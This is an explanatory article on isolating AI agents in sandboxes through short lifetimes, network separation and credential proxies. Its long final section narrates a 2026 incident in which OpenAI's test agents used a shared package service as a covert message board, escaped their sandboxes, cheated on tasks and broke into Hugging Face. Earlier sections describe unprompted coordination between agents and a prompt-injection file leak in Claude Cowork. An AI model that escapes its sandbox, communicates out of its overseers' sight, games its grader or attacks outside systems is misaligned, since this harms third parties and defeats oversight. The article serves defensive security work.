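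Environments kept for a single user or long-lived agent last longest. The Kubernetes project is developing Agent Sandbox for this purpose, although operators can also use it for shorter jobs. Kubernetes (2026) describes a workspace that may sit idle for hours between tasks and then resume where it left off, and gives a weeks-long collaboration as one possible use. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* documentation says that an agent can reconnect to the same environment across sessions and find its installed packages, files and unfinished work. People want this because repeating the setup is tedious. A persistent sandbox can still be well isolated, because Agent Sandbox can use gVisor or Kata Containers to separate the agent from the host. The software can also delete sandboxes on a schedule, but they are ephemeral only if their stored files are deleted too and the deletion comes at the end of a piece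 of work.

### Hard cases

Suppose an operator saves a snapshot of the invoice machine in the evening and resumes it the next morning. If the agent continues the same task, it is working in the same environment, which was paused overnight. That environment is ephemeral as long as the operator deletes both the machine and the snapshot when the task ends. If the operator uses the resumed machine for a different task, the environment is persistent, even if it runs on new hardware. A snapshot taken before any agent has used the machine serves as an image, and starting a hundred machines from it carries nothing from one task to another.

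A new virtual machine that mounts yesterday's workspace does not meet the definition of short-lived unless someone has checked the workspace. The new kernel, processes and system disk clear out any malware that was in the old ones, but a malicious script in the workspace is still there. Kubernetes documents a set-up of this kind, which attaches stored workspaces to machines that are already running, so an inventory of new machines would be misleading. A new machine that downloads the project from its repository also receives yesterday's work, but a repository can limit this to changes a reviewer has approved, while the mount passes on everything, including hidden folders that no reviewer opened.

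The phrase "warm pool" covers two practices. In the one that Kubernetes describes, the operator starts machines in advance. A machine that has sat unused for three hours has no earlier work to pass on, so its age doesn't matter. In the other, the operator returns a used machine to the pool for another customer. Deleting the first customer's files is not enough, because a process, a changed setting or a copied credential may remain. The operator has to rebuild the machine from a clean image, which makes it a new environment. Reusing a machine without rebuilding it is the worst of the cases here, because an attacker who has compromised one customer's environment can reach another customer's data.

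A fresh container that holds a year-long token also fails to be short-lived. The container might last ten minutes, but anyone who copies the token in that time can use it for the rest of the year. The operator can revoke the token when the task ends, or keep it out of the container with a proxy like the one in Anthropic's hosted service. With the proxy, the real credential can outlast the session because the agent never holds it.

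Finally, an agent might spend three weeks converting a large program to another language, in a machine that the operator then destroys along with its credentials. This environment is ephemeral if only the checked program leaves it. The task must have a definite end, however, because a machine assigned to an open-ended task, such as looking after an inbox, could run for years without being destroyed. Three weeks is also a long time for an attacker to control a machine, even one that leaves nothing behind.

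### How much does replacement help?

A simple model shows how the length of a machine's life affects its exposure. Let *r* be the rate at which compromises arrive, per hour, and let *T* be the number of hours between replacements. The model assumes that:

- compromises arrive at random, at a constant rate;
- each one lasts until the operator replaces the machine, because nobody detects it sooner;
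- replacement takes no time and always produces a clean machine.

The chance that an attacker already controls a machine of age *t* is then 1 − e^(−*rt*). Averaging this over all ages from 0 to *T* gives the expected fraction of time compromised:

1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

When *rT* is small, this is close to *rT*/2, because an attack happens on average about halfway through a machine's life. The table uses an illustrative rate of *r* = 0.001, or one compromise per 1,000 hours on average.

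| Time between replacements | Expected time compromised | Average stay of an attacker who gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.05% | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | 1.2% | 12 hours |
| 168 hours (one week) | 7.9% | 86 hours |
| 720 hours (30 days) | 29% | 403 hours |

For the three-week conversion project, the figure is 21%.

The only benefit of replacing machines is that an attacker has less time on each one. Break-ins are just as likely: over 720 hours, the chance of at least one is about 51%, whether the operator uses a single machine or 720 machines in turn. The time limit helps a great deal against an attacker who needs days to explore a company's systems, but hardly at all against one who can copy the customers' addresses in ten seconds.

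It is also optimistic to assume that attackers arrive at random. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, models security as a game in which an attacker and a defender each spend resources to seize control of a machine, and neither can see who holds it until they move. If the defender replaces the machine on a regular schedule, an attacker who learns when the last replacement happened can predict the next ones, strike just after each, and hold the machine almost all the time. The paper therefore recommends irregular intervals against such an attacker. Irregular intervals would not help the invoice agent if the project contained a file of hidden instructions, because every new machine would load the same file and the agent would soon read it.

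Frequent replacement can deter an attack. In one of Bowers and colleagues' examples, an attacker spends $10,000 to steal 10,000 keys, each worth $4 a year. The keys bring in $40,000 a year, so the attacker needs three months to recover the cost. If the company changes its keys slightly more often than that, the theft is unprofitable. This argument depends on attacks being expensive, and planting a text file for an agent to read costs almost nothing.

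The model's last assumption, that replacement always produces a clean machine, matters most. If a compromise sits in a mounted workspace that lasts for 720 hours, replacing the machine every hour does not remove it. *T* is then the lifetime of the workspace, and the expected time compromised is 29% again. Even if only one compromise in ten lands in the workspace and the other nine land in the machine, which the operator still replaces every hour, the expected time compromised is about 3.6%, roughly 70 times the figure for an environment where nothing survives. Replacing the machine every minute would barely lower it, but replacing the workspace every hour along with the machine would bring it back to 0.05%.

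## What it means to be cut off from the network

Frequently replacing machines does little to stop an attacker who can copy a list of customer addresses in ten seconds. Restricting where the machines can send data does far more. Network separation still allows approved connections, and few useful agents can work without them, so most of the work is finding out which connections exist and what each one gives access to.

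### Four degrees of separation

The strictest arrangement is a sandbox with no network. An agent can still work there, because a harness outside the sandbox can call the model and pass its commands in. The invoice repair would work without a network, since the project and its test tools are already on the disk, but a task that needs a new package halfway through would fail. Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design normally gives sandboxes no outside connections. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning, also describes switching off the network wherever possible.

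Operators can relax this rule during set-up and enforce it once the agent starts work. The cloud version of Codex blocks the internet by default while the agent works but lets set-up scripts use it to install packages, according to OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, a page of its Chinese-language documentation. Similarly, for tasks that needed wider network access during set-up, the *Avalon-M1* team changed the sandbox's rules before the agent's first command and waited for the new ones to take effect. This works as long as whoever writes the set-up script can predict what the agent will need.

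At the next degree of separation, the sandbox can read cached packages or web pages from an internal server but cannot contact the sites they came from. An agent can install common packages and read documentation, but it cannot get a package released that morning or call a live service. The sandboxes in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) can send package requests to internal mirrors or to selected snapshots of a registry. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment*, found that ChatGPT's container blocked ordinary outgoing requests from code but let package installers fetch through curated internal proxies. Engineers use "cache" both for a server filled in advance, which is cut off from the internet, and for one that fetches an item from the internet when a sandbox first requests it.

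An allowlist permits live connections to named destinations. It suits an agent that has to call a particular service, push a branch to a repository or download a trained model. A proxy outside the sandbox receives each request and refuses any that the list does not cover. In *Avalon-M1*, the rules form an ordered list that can match the site, the path within it and the type of request. The proxy sends each refusal immediately with a reason, so the agent's tools fail instead of hanging.

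Allowlists vary widely in length, so two products that both advertise one can offer very different protection. The research agents in *Caging the Agents* could contact three sites. The coding agents in *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of how agents cope with locked-down environments, could contact 205 domains, on a list adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. GitHub's *Customize the firewall* describes a recommended allowlist that is on by default for Copilot's agent.

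The loosest arrangement is open egress with logging. It permits nearly any task, including research on websites that nobody could list beforehand, and Codex offers it as the "unrestricted" setting, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. It is also a sensible way to draw up an allowlist. *Avalon-M1*, for example, has an audit mode that records the requests a set of rules would have refused but lets them through. Logging blocks nothing, though, so this arrangement is not network separation. The log may not help much afterwards either. Anthropic points out that once hidden instructions have steered an agent into sending data away, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. OpenAI reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions involving outside services during a UK AI Security Institute evaluation that gave it open internet access without specifying how it could use that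 access.

### What lies behind an allowed connection

The degrees above describe what a sandbox can contact directly. They say little about what those systems can contact in turn. Take two sandboxes, A and B, each allowed to contact a single internal package service, which is itself allowed to contact the internet:

```
A  →  package service  →  internet
B  →  package service
```

An arrow means "can open a connection to". A and B each have one connection, to an internal server. Neither has a direct link to the internet or to the other.

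The transitive reach of A is everything reachable by following arrows from A. Here that is the package service and the internet, so an allowlist with one entry gives A a path to every public server. A may not be able to use this path, since the service is supposed to fetch packages and not carry arbitrary requests for its clients. But whether the service carries such requests depends on its own code and settings, which A's network rules don't control. It is therefore safer to count the path unless a separate control closes it. OpenAI takes roughly this position. After agents got out through a package service in July 2026, it stopped allowing its riskiest workloads "direct or transitive" internet access.

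B is not in A's transitive reach, because no arrow leads to it. Data can still get from A to B if A can store it in the package service and B can read it there. The arrows in the diagram show who can open a connection, so this route would appear only if they showed how data moves. A and B don't have to exist at the same time, because the data can stay in the service long after the operator has destroyed A. A shared store therefore undermines both separation and short lifetimes.

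A network-separated environment therefore has to pass two tests:

1. There is no unapproved path out. Every chain of connections from the sandbox, followed through every service it can contact, ends somewhere that a person has approved.
2. There is no shared place that one sandbox can write and another can read.

Small changes to the package service alter the results:

| Package service | Unapproved path to the internet | Path between A and B |
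|---|---|---|
| Fetches from the internet on request, accepts uploads | Yes | Yes |
| Fetches from the internet on request, refuses uploads | Yes | Yes, if B can see what A made it fetch |
| Filled in advance with no outside connection, accepts uploads | No | Yes |
| Filled in advance with no outside connection, refuses uploads | No | No |

The second row is easy to get wrong because A can in effect write to a service using only read requests, if the service keeps what it fetches and so changes its contents when A asks for something. Giving each sandbox its own package service would remove that shared place, but if both services still lead to the open internet, the agents could instead use any public page where one can post and the other can read.

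### Do agents use a channel that nobody told them about?

The second test matters because agents can communicate without being asked to. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, using groups of four agents. Each agent had a short arithmetic task and a small store for notes, which its instructions described as a convenience for its own work. All four agents shared the store, but the instructions didn't mention other agents.

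Two of the four tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, an agent had to multiply the digit sum of 861298, which is 34, by the digit sum of 659838, which is 39, but only another agent had the second set of digits. Each agent wrote its half to the store, checked it again, found an entry with the name it needed, read it and submitted the right answer, 1,326.

In the most relevant comparison, the researchers kept the interface identical but gave every agent a private store. Joint success fell from 49 of 50 runs to none. In a second version, which another researcher built separately, it fell from 47 of 50 to none. The instructions also mattered. When the team removed a sentence that told agents to check their workspace again before submitting, the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra's agents read one another's entries fell from all 50 to one. Editing the instructions instead of separating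 the stores would still be unreliable, because the sentence that led agents to read one another's entries was ordinary advice that nobody would have flagged.

The experiment made discovery easy, because the tasks could not be solved without the missing half and the task text supplied the name under which the other agent was likely to file it. An agent can also read an entry without meaning to communicate. In the same run, two agents with unrelated problems happened to choose the same name for their notes, and one read the other's result and dismissed it as an error. This hardly matters for the second test, since data crossed between environments whether or not any agent understood that other agents were present.

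### Arrows that an inspection can miss

A diagram of an agent's network connections is incomplete without its tools. Willison found that ChatGPT's container had general outbound access blocked but also had a privileged tool for fetching selected public addresses. A calendar or database tool that runs outside the sandbox is also a connection. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) lists ten kinds of effect that one coding agent could have through its tools. After Takashita removed all the tools listed for each effect, the agent could still produce five of the ten through the command line.

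Blocking a sandbox's outgoing traffic does not stop other machines from connecting to it. *Sandman* (2026), a service that runs sandboxes for training agents, blocked outgoing traffic from some sandboxes but at first required no password on the port that receives their commands. In a live test, an unrelated container on the same cluster ran commands inside those sandboxes. If a sandbox is grading another agent's work, such access could change the grade. The service now requires a separate token for each sandbox and restricts who can connect to it.

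Isolation can also change over time. Takashita gives the example of four computers in two pairs, whose links switch at every step. Each computer is linked only to its partner at even steps, and the links run between the pairs at odd steps. Someone who inspects at an even step sees no traffic between the pairs, so they block nothing and contain nothing. An agent's sandbox behaves the same way when its rules change between set-up and work. A check made while the agent is working would miss a connection that was open ten minutes earlier and may open again for grading.

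Takashita's remedy is to check which paths can exist instead of relying on observed traffic. In a trading application, a check of this kind caught all eight holes he had planted, while the existing check, which searched for forbidden strings, caught two. The exact score means little because he built the application and chose the holes. The principle is sound, though, and fairly old. Takashita links it to capability systems, a design from the 1960s that restricts a program by the access it has been given, not by how it has behaved. He also cites a separate problem that Butler Lampson described in 1973, which is that a confined program can leak information through channels nobody thought to list. Even a sandbox with no network may have such channels. Abdollahi and colleagues, for example, exclude leaks through shared processor hardware from Airlock's guarantees. The two tests therefore depend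 on a complete list of connections and stores.

### An allowed site comes with all its functions

The first test is whether somebody approved each destination, but an approved destination can still let data reach the wrong people. Claude Cowork's proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's API, which the product needs in order to work. The same API also accepts file uploads from every Anthropic customer. An outside party reported that Claude, if it followed instructions hidden in a file, could send other files from the user's folder to an Anthropic account that an attacker controlled. The virtual machine's isolation was not breached. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on its approved list. The design rested on the assumption that only trusted parties could access data sent to a trusted company.

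Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that approving a site approves everything that anyone can do there. Some short allowlists look less strict by this definition. The operations agents in *Caging the Agents* could contact only three sites, but two of those belong to Slack and Telegram, which deliver messages to other people. *Caging the Agents* correctly argues that its rules keep an agent from reaching arbitrary mail servers whatever its instructions, but this doesn't establish who reads the messages an agent sends through an approved service.

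Access to a site that looks like only a library can also be a problem. *Avalon-M1* used coding tasks from SWE-rebench V2. For the Go tasks, the public package service would supply any later version of the project the agent was meant to repair, so an agent with permission to install packages could have downloaded the finished repair. *Tracekit Box* adds that this service fetches from other sites at its callers' request, so approving it alone lets data pass from the sandbox to those sites, which brings back the problem of transitive reach.

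Operators can approve less than a whole site. Codex can limit requests to the three types that normally only retrieve information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the agent can still put data in the address it requests. *Avalon-M1* can allow one path on a site and refuse the rest. To enforce these rules, the proxy must read encrypted traffic, since otherwise it can see little more than the site's name. The sandbox's programs therefore have to accept a certificate issued by the operator in place of the site's own. The Beam team installed one everywhere its sandboxes' programs look for certificates. Some programs accept only the site's own certificate and stop working when given the operator's.

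Anthropic's fix added a proxy that forwards a request to Anthropic's API only if the request carries the token issued to that Cowork session. Besides limiting paths and request types, the fix controls which account receives the data, which the original allowlist did not.

### Credentials that the agent never holds

An agent that has to use an outside service usually needs a credential for it, and a credential kept inside the sandbox can leak. *Caging the Agents* reports that an audit of a healthcare company's agents found 12 service keys in a start-up file. The fix was to give each agent a proxy, running in a separate container, that adds the keys to outgoing requests. The proxy in Anthropic's hosted service works the same way, and Anthropic suggests this pattern for high-security uses of its agent software.

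The agent can still use the token for as long as the proxy handles its requests. If the token allows its holder to delete branches, the agent can send a request to delete branches, and the proxy will add the token. But the agent cannot copy the token and give it to someone to use later from another machine. Injection prevents theft of the token, but only the token's permissions and the proxy's rules limit its misuse.

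The proxy also has to identify which sandbox sent each request, or one agent might use another's access. *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running several coding agents on one machine, gives each sandbox a random token that it must present to use its own proxy. On Linux, the sandboxes' connection points are visible to one another, so without the token any sandbox could use any proxy.

### One request through Tracekit Box

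*Tracekit Box*, an open-source system that Bravish Ghosh of Cygnux Labs described in October 2026, combines most of these ideas. Its microVMs have no network card, only a few channels to a program on the host. For example, the invoice agent could look up a bug report on GitHub using a token that the developer has tied to GitHub's API.

1. The agent's program writes an ordinary web request. Where the token should be, it has a placeholder, a label followed by 32 random characters. The real token is on the host.
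2. A small forwarder in the microVM passes the request over a channel to a proxy on the host, which serves this microVM alone.
3. The proxy finds the site on the allowlist and looks up its numerical address. It refuses addresses that belong to private networks, to the host itself or to the internal service from which cloud machines obtain credentials, even if the allowlist names them.
4. The proxy asks the signer, a separate program that the microVM cannot reach, to decide on the connection. The signer applies its policy and adds a signed entry to the record. If it does not answer, nothing connects.
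5. The proxy connects to the exact address that it checked, and confirms that the encrypted connection names the same site as the request.
6. Because this site has a token tied to it, the proxy decrypts the request. It replaces the placeholder with the real token in the one header where the token belongs, encrypts the request again and sends it on. The record shows that the agent used the token and where, but not its value.
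7. GitHub's answer comes back through the proxy, which blanks out the token if the answer happens to repeat it.

If the signer allows it, a request to a site that isn't on the list waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it, and fails if nobody does. The proxy doesn't look up the site's address until the request is approved, because the lookup would send the requested name to outside servers, and an agent could put data in the name. If the agent puts the placeholder in the wrong part of a request that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request. The placeholder could get out on encrypted connections that the proxy doesn't read, but it would be useless to whoever received it.

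Ghosh ran 13 checks of the complete system on real virtualisation hardware, and all passed. They confirmed, among other things, that the microVM had no network card, that a request to an unlisted site failed when nobody approved it, that the proxy blocked the cloud-credentials address, and that the token reached its intended site only through the right header. He also fed malformed data to the parts of the system that read untrusted input, and found and fixed nine faults. The worst could have sent the real token to the wrong site while the record showed the right one, because the proxy and the receiving server could interpret a request's destination differently. This illustrates Anthropic's warning that the parts a team builds for itself tend to be the weakest. In Anthropic's own products, the virtual machines and gVisor had proved dependable, but the home-made allowlist proxy failed.

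The tests were scripted attempts at known weak points, about one for each promise the system makes, and nobody has yet put a capable agent in the microVM and told it to escape. Ghosh did not measure how much the system slows an agent down, and he tried it on only one host with a handful of microVMs. The first version also runs Firecracker without the jailer, the wrapper that restricts an attacker who breaks through. By design, the system records what happens inside the microVM only when it crosses one of the channels, and it does not judge what the agent sends to an approved site. It would probably not have prevented the original Cowork leak, since the files went to an approved destination and the user's real credential never had to leave.

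### Why the controls sit outside, and in two layers

Ghosh decided against putting a monitor inside the microVM because code with full control of a machine can stop a monitor running there, starve it of processor time or feed it false information. Airlock keeps its supervisor in a separate machine for the same reason. Instructions to the model offer even weaker protection. Winninger (2026) observes in *Steerability via constraints* that no prompt can grant or revoke isolation that a virtual machine and a network filter enforce, though his experiment tested coding rules and a documentation tool, not those two parts of his system.

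Configuring the programs in a sandbox to use a proxy is a common but incomplete measure, because a program that ignores the setting can reach the network directly unless something blocks every other route. *Permission Denied* uses a firewall rule that rejects any traffic from the agent's account that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from programs that the agent's programs start. The agent must also be unable to change the rules. *Sandman* installs its network rules before the agent's container starts, using a privilege the container lacks. Podala Narasimha's design gives the agent no route to the Kubernetes control server, which it could otherwise use to rewrite the policy.

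Anthropic's repair to Cowork seems to break this principle, because the new proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic explains that its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, and that the request's origin can be identified only inside the virtual machine. But an agent that took over the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. Tracekit Box suggests using a proxy on the host that serves a single microVM. This proxy can also identify where each request came from, and the agent cannot reach it.

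Even a control outside the sandbox can fail, through a bug or a careless edit, so a second one is worth having. If two layers miss a forbidden connection with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their failures are independent, both miss it with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂. With illustrative values of 2% and 5%, that is 0.1%. If there is also a 1% chance of a fault that disables both layers, such as an error in a shared settings file, the probability rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, which is about 11 times as high. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared fault. An agent that keeps probing raises the risk further, because it can look for the shared fault on purpose.

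Independence therefore matters more than the number of layers. A proxy and a firewall on the same host are two controls against a misbehaving program, but an agent that takes over the host can disable both. A firewall elsewhere in the network would still work. Since the incident, OpenAI has put separate controls around its sandboxes and around the wider cluster. The outer firewall must also be strict, because if it allows all traffic from the host, an agent that controls the host can connect to anything. Long lists of IP addresses work poorly for this because, as Podala Narasimha notes, outside services change their addresses. A simpler rule is to let the host connect only to an egress service on another machine. The Beam design sends approved traffic through such a service, which logs requests by sandbox. The service also keeps a cache for the whole cluster, so it must pass the second test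 like any other shared store.

The extra protection modestly slows sandbox creation. In *Sandman*, the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 seconds to 3.7 with the outgoing and incoming rules in place. Six sandboxes there were labeled as having their outgoing traffic blocked, but all six reached the internet because the software that created them had never installed the rule.

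## When isolated agents share a service: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from sandboxes that had no direct internet connection and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but all the sandboxes could contact the same package service, which could contact the internet. This was the same arrangement as A, B and the package service in the previous section, at the scale of a research cluster.

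### A reasonable-looking layout

OpenAI trained and tested its models in a system that gave each run its own container. OpenAI says engineers controlled the network separately from the container, and the rules varied between workloads. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. Agents installed software through an internal copy of Artifactory, a package manager made by JFrog, which was similar to the internal mirrors in the Beam design.

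Each run used new containers, but the package service kept running between runs and retained what agents put in it. It had internet access so that it could fetch packages. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the service, which let agents write files as well as download packages. The layout therefore failed both tests for network separation. Inspecting only the containers would not have revealed this, because they were short-lived and had no direct route out.

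### From a shared note to a break-in

The incident began during ordinary training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files its sandbox could not reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, but it left a file in the service. On 12 May another agent, whose task also needed a file it could not get, left a note in the service asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. According to OpenAI, this took no hacking because the shared credential already allowed it.

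By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service, partly using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the same time. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the service during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the alert to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and to reach other systems, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

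The agents' activity overloaded the service, and it went down late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after it came online. They had a new message board that afternoon.

On 9 July, an agent broke out of its sandbox, took full control of the virtual machine hosting it, and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls refused the connection, but the agent then got out through the package service. Blocking direct connections did not contain the agent because the service gave it another route.

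Once online, the agents looked for answers to their test tasks and guessed that Hugging Face might host them. They found credentials that some Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's production systems. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that serve datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

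OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the service's accounts. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster. Agents running on a different model had also found secrets that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain control of it. Starting each run in a new container did not prevent this, because the secrets were in the service.

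On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. It disclosed its role on 21 July.

### Why the rebuild did not work

The July rebuild fixed the problems the responders knew about. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. The rebuild also wiped the message board. The first three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed, so an early check would have been reassuring.

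However, every sandbox could still contact the service, the service could still contact the internet, and agents could still leave something in the service for others to find. OpenAI had closed particular ways of misusing those connections, which would have been enough only if no others existed. Willison points out that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. The agents may not have used all eight, but with that many flaws, fixing one could offer little protection. Cutting the service's connection to the internet would have removed the route without anyone having to find the flaws first.

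A team had seen the message board in May, and the on-call staff had seen it in June, but OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July outage did not recognize its significance. They were repairing a compromised server, so a clean rebuild seemed sensible, but it was a poor response to agents that had learned to use any shared server to reach each other and the internet.

The rebuild could not change the agents' model either. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board and the route to the internet existed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later review of one of the training runs behind this model. As training went on, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common. Agents also probed the surrounding infrastructure more, and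 sometimes earned rewards for it. Wiping the server removed the agents' notes, but the model probably still tended to look for places to leave them, because its weights carry what it learned from one run to the next. The review does not establish how much this tendency contributed to the July break-in.

### Impossible tasks beside a shared service

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks based on real flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, notes that the most successful model in the benchmark's original paper solved 157 of them. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved, across many attempts. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the shared board during the incident were among these 198.

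The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, and the other 700 accounted for 7%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others ((93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47).

Being stuck is only part of the explanation. Agents with unsolved tasks work for longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason. The benchmark's creators say only that some of the 198 tasks may be impossible. Many agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but they carried on for days because they had read about the public version of the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found the answer. Like the stuck agents, they saw no acceptable way to finish.

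A shared service makes this kind of persistence much more dangerous. Suppose each of *n* agents has an independent probability *q* of finding a way out. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports an estimate from California's November lawsuit that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board. With *n* = 1,200 and an illustrative *q* of 0.1%, the probability that at least one agent gets out is about 70%, but on average only 1.2 do. If a successful agent can post its method where the others will read it, all 1,200 may get out. Sharing also raises *q*, because agents can build on each other's partial results, as they did in May.

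Making agents less inclined to try would also help. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the harness and instructions its customers get. If *q* fell 100-fold in the example, the probability that any agent got out would drop from 70% to about 1.2%. An agent that did get out could still do as much damage, because it could reach the same systems through the service.

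The two tasks from May show that isolation can itself make a task impossible. Both needed files from outside the sandbox, and at least the first had become impossible only because OpenAI had blocked the internet. An operator who tightens network rules should therefore check that each task can still be finished with what is inside. If no model has ever solved a task, the operator can run it with no shared service, or with a disposable copy that has no outside connection, and can limit how long the agent keeps trying. OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken task or stop, and to expect credit for doing so. This would make agents less likely to try to get out of the sandbox, although an agent may not be able to tell an impossible task from a very hard one.

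### What OpenAI changed

In an emergency response on 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, required a microVM for every workload in the research container system, initially denied them all outbound network access, and removed Artifactory from that system. Four parts of its longer-term plan concern execution and networks.

- **Virtual-machine sandboxes.** High-risk or untrusted code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. This alone would not have closed the route through the package service, which agents could contact from inside their sandboxes.
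- **Two network layers.** One set of controls applies at the sandbox and an independent set applies across the wider cluster.
- **No direct or transitive internet access for high-risk work.** This addresses the cause of the incident most directly. High-risk workloads may contact only a service that holds cached internet content, and only when they need it. Other research workloads may use that service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case.
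- **Hardened, restricted or replaced services.** Any service that sandboxes can still contact must not offer an easier way around the other controls.

The cached service in the third measure is itself shared, so live fetching could still let data pass between sandboxes.

It is less clear how much of this was in place by late summer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI says it now requires stronger sandboxes, has added network controls and has removed potentially vulnerable shared services. It adds that a significant number of workloads remained paused because they did not yet meet the new standard. The technical report of 26 August lists OpenAI's measures under the heading "Changes made" but describes many of them as still in progress. For example, OpenAI "is narrowing or removing" outside access, and services "are being isolated,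 restricted, or replaced".

In October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that OpenAI would go further and stop letting its frontier models use the internet during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, describes an offline environment with several layers of isolation, which the company tested by having its own strongest models attack it. Those models still escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Finding such flaws in a deliberate test is much better than finding them through another company's incident report, but even the stronger design had all of them when testing began.

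Shortly before, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a real failure had led OpenAI to pause training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, but this time monitors caught it. OpenAI gave the details in its 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, where it did not claim that its sandboxes were impossible to breach. OpenAI now pauses work automatically if a frontier research model reaches the internet. A tool called Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It was still in development in August, and OpenAI's *Safety* page dates it to 9 November.

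| Measure | Status in August | Later evidence, to 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes | Required for high-risk code; many workloads paused until they complied | OpenAI's test agents escaped from hardened virtual machines |
| Two network layers | In place for some workloads; tighter limits on outside access in progress | Test agents found new paths out; a configuration error let a research model online in September |
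| No direct or transitive internet access for high-risk work | Announced as a technical restriction, with a cached service as the exception | OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access |
| Hardened or replaced services | Artifactory removed from research containers; work on other services in progress | Test agents communicated between supposedly isolated tasks |

Almost all the evidence about these measures comes from OpenAI. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident in August. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the missed warnings in May and June, the decision to rebuild the service or the later repairs.

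### An old mistake or a new kind of attacker?

Some security engineers see the incident as a familiar failure to divide up a network. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI put models trained to exploit software in an environment that nobody had designed for hostile code. The agents were isolated from one another, but all of them could reach a shared component with network access, which he calls "just bad design". He points out that engineers have dealt with leaky sandboxes for more than 30 years, and that they design modern ones, such as those in web browsers, on the assumption that somebody will eventually break out. Dubach similarly describes an allowed dependency that became a path to the internet.

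Much of the record supports Horatau. The first message board relied on a credential that OpenAI had handed out too widely, not on a software flaw. People at OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the break-in. The outbound controls stopped an agent that had full control of a virtual machine, which suggests that a similar block around the package service could also have worked. California's lawsuit also alleges a pattern of failures. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports that the state alleges OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigations. These are allegations, and the escape count would be more informative with a definition of an escape and the number of runs in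 which one could have happened.

OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' abilities. It had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case in which a group of automated agents attacked without authorisation, and a "warning shot" for the industry. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers consider it the first real loss of control over an AI system, though one with limited immediate consequences. The models have since become stronger. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

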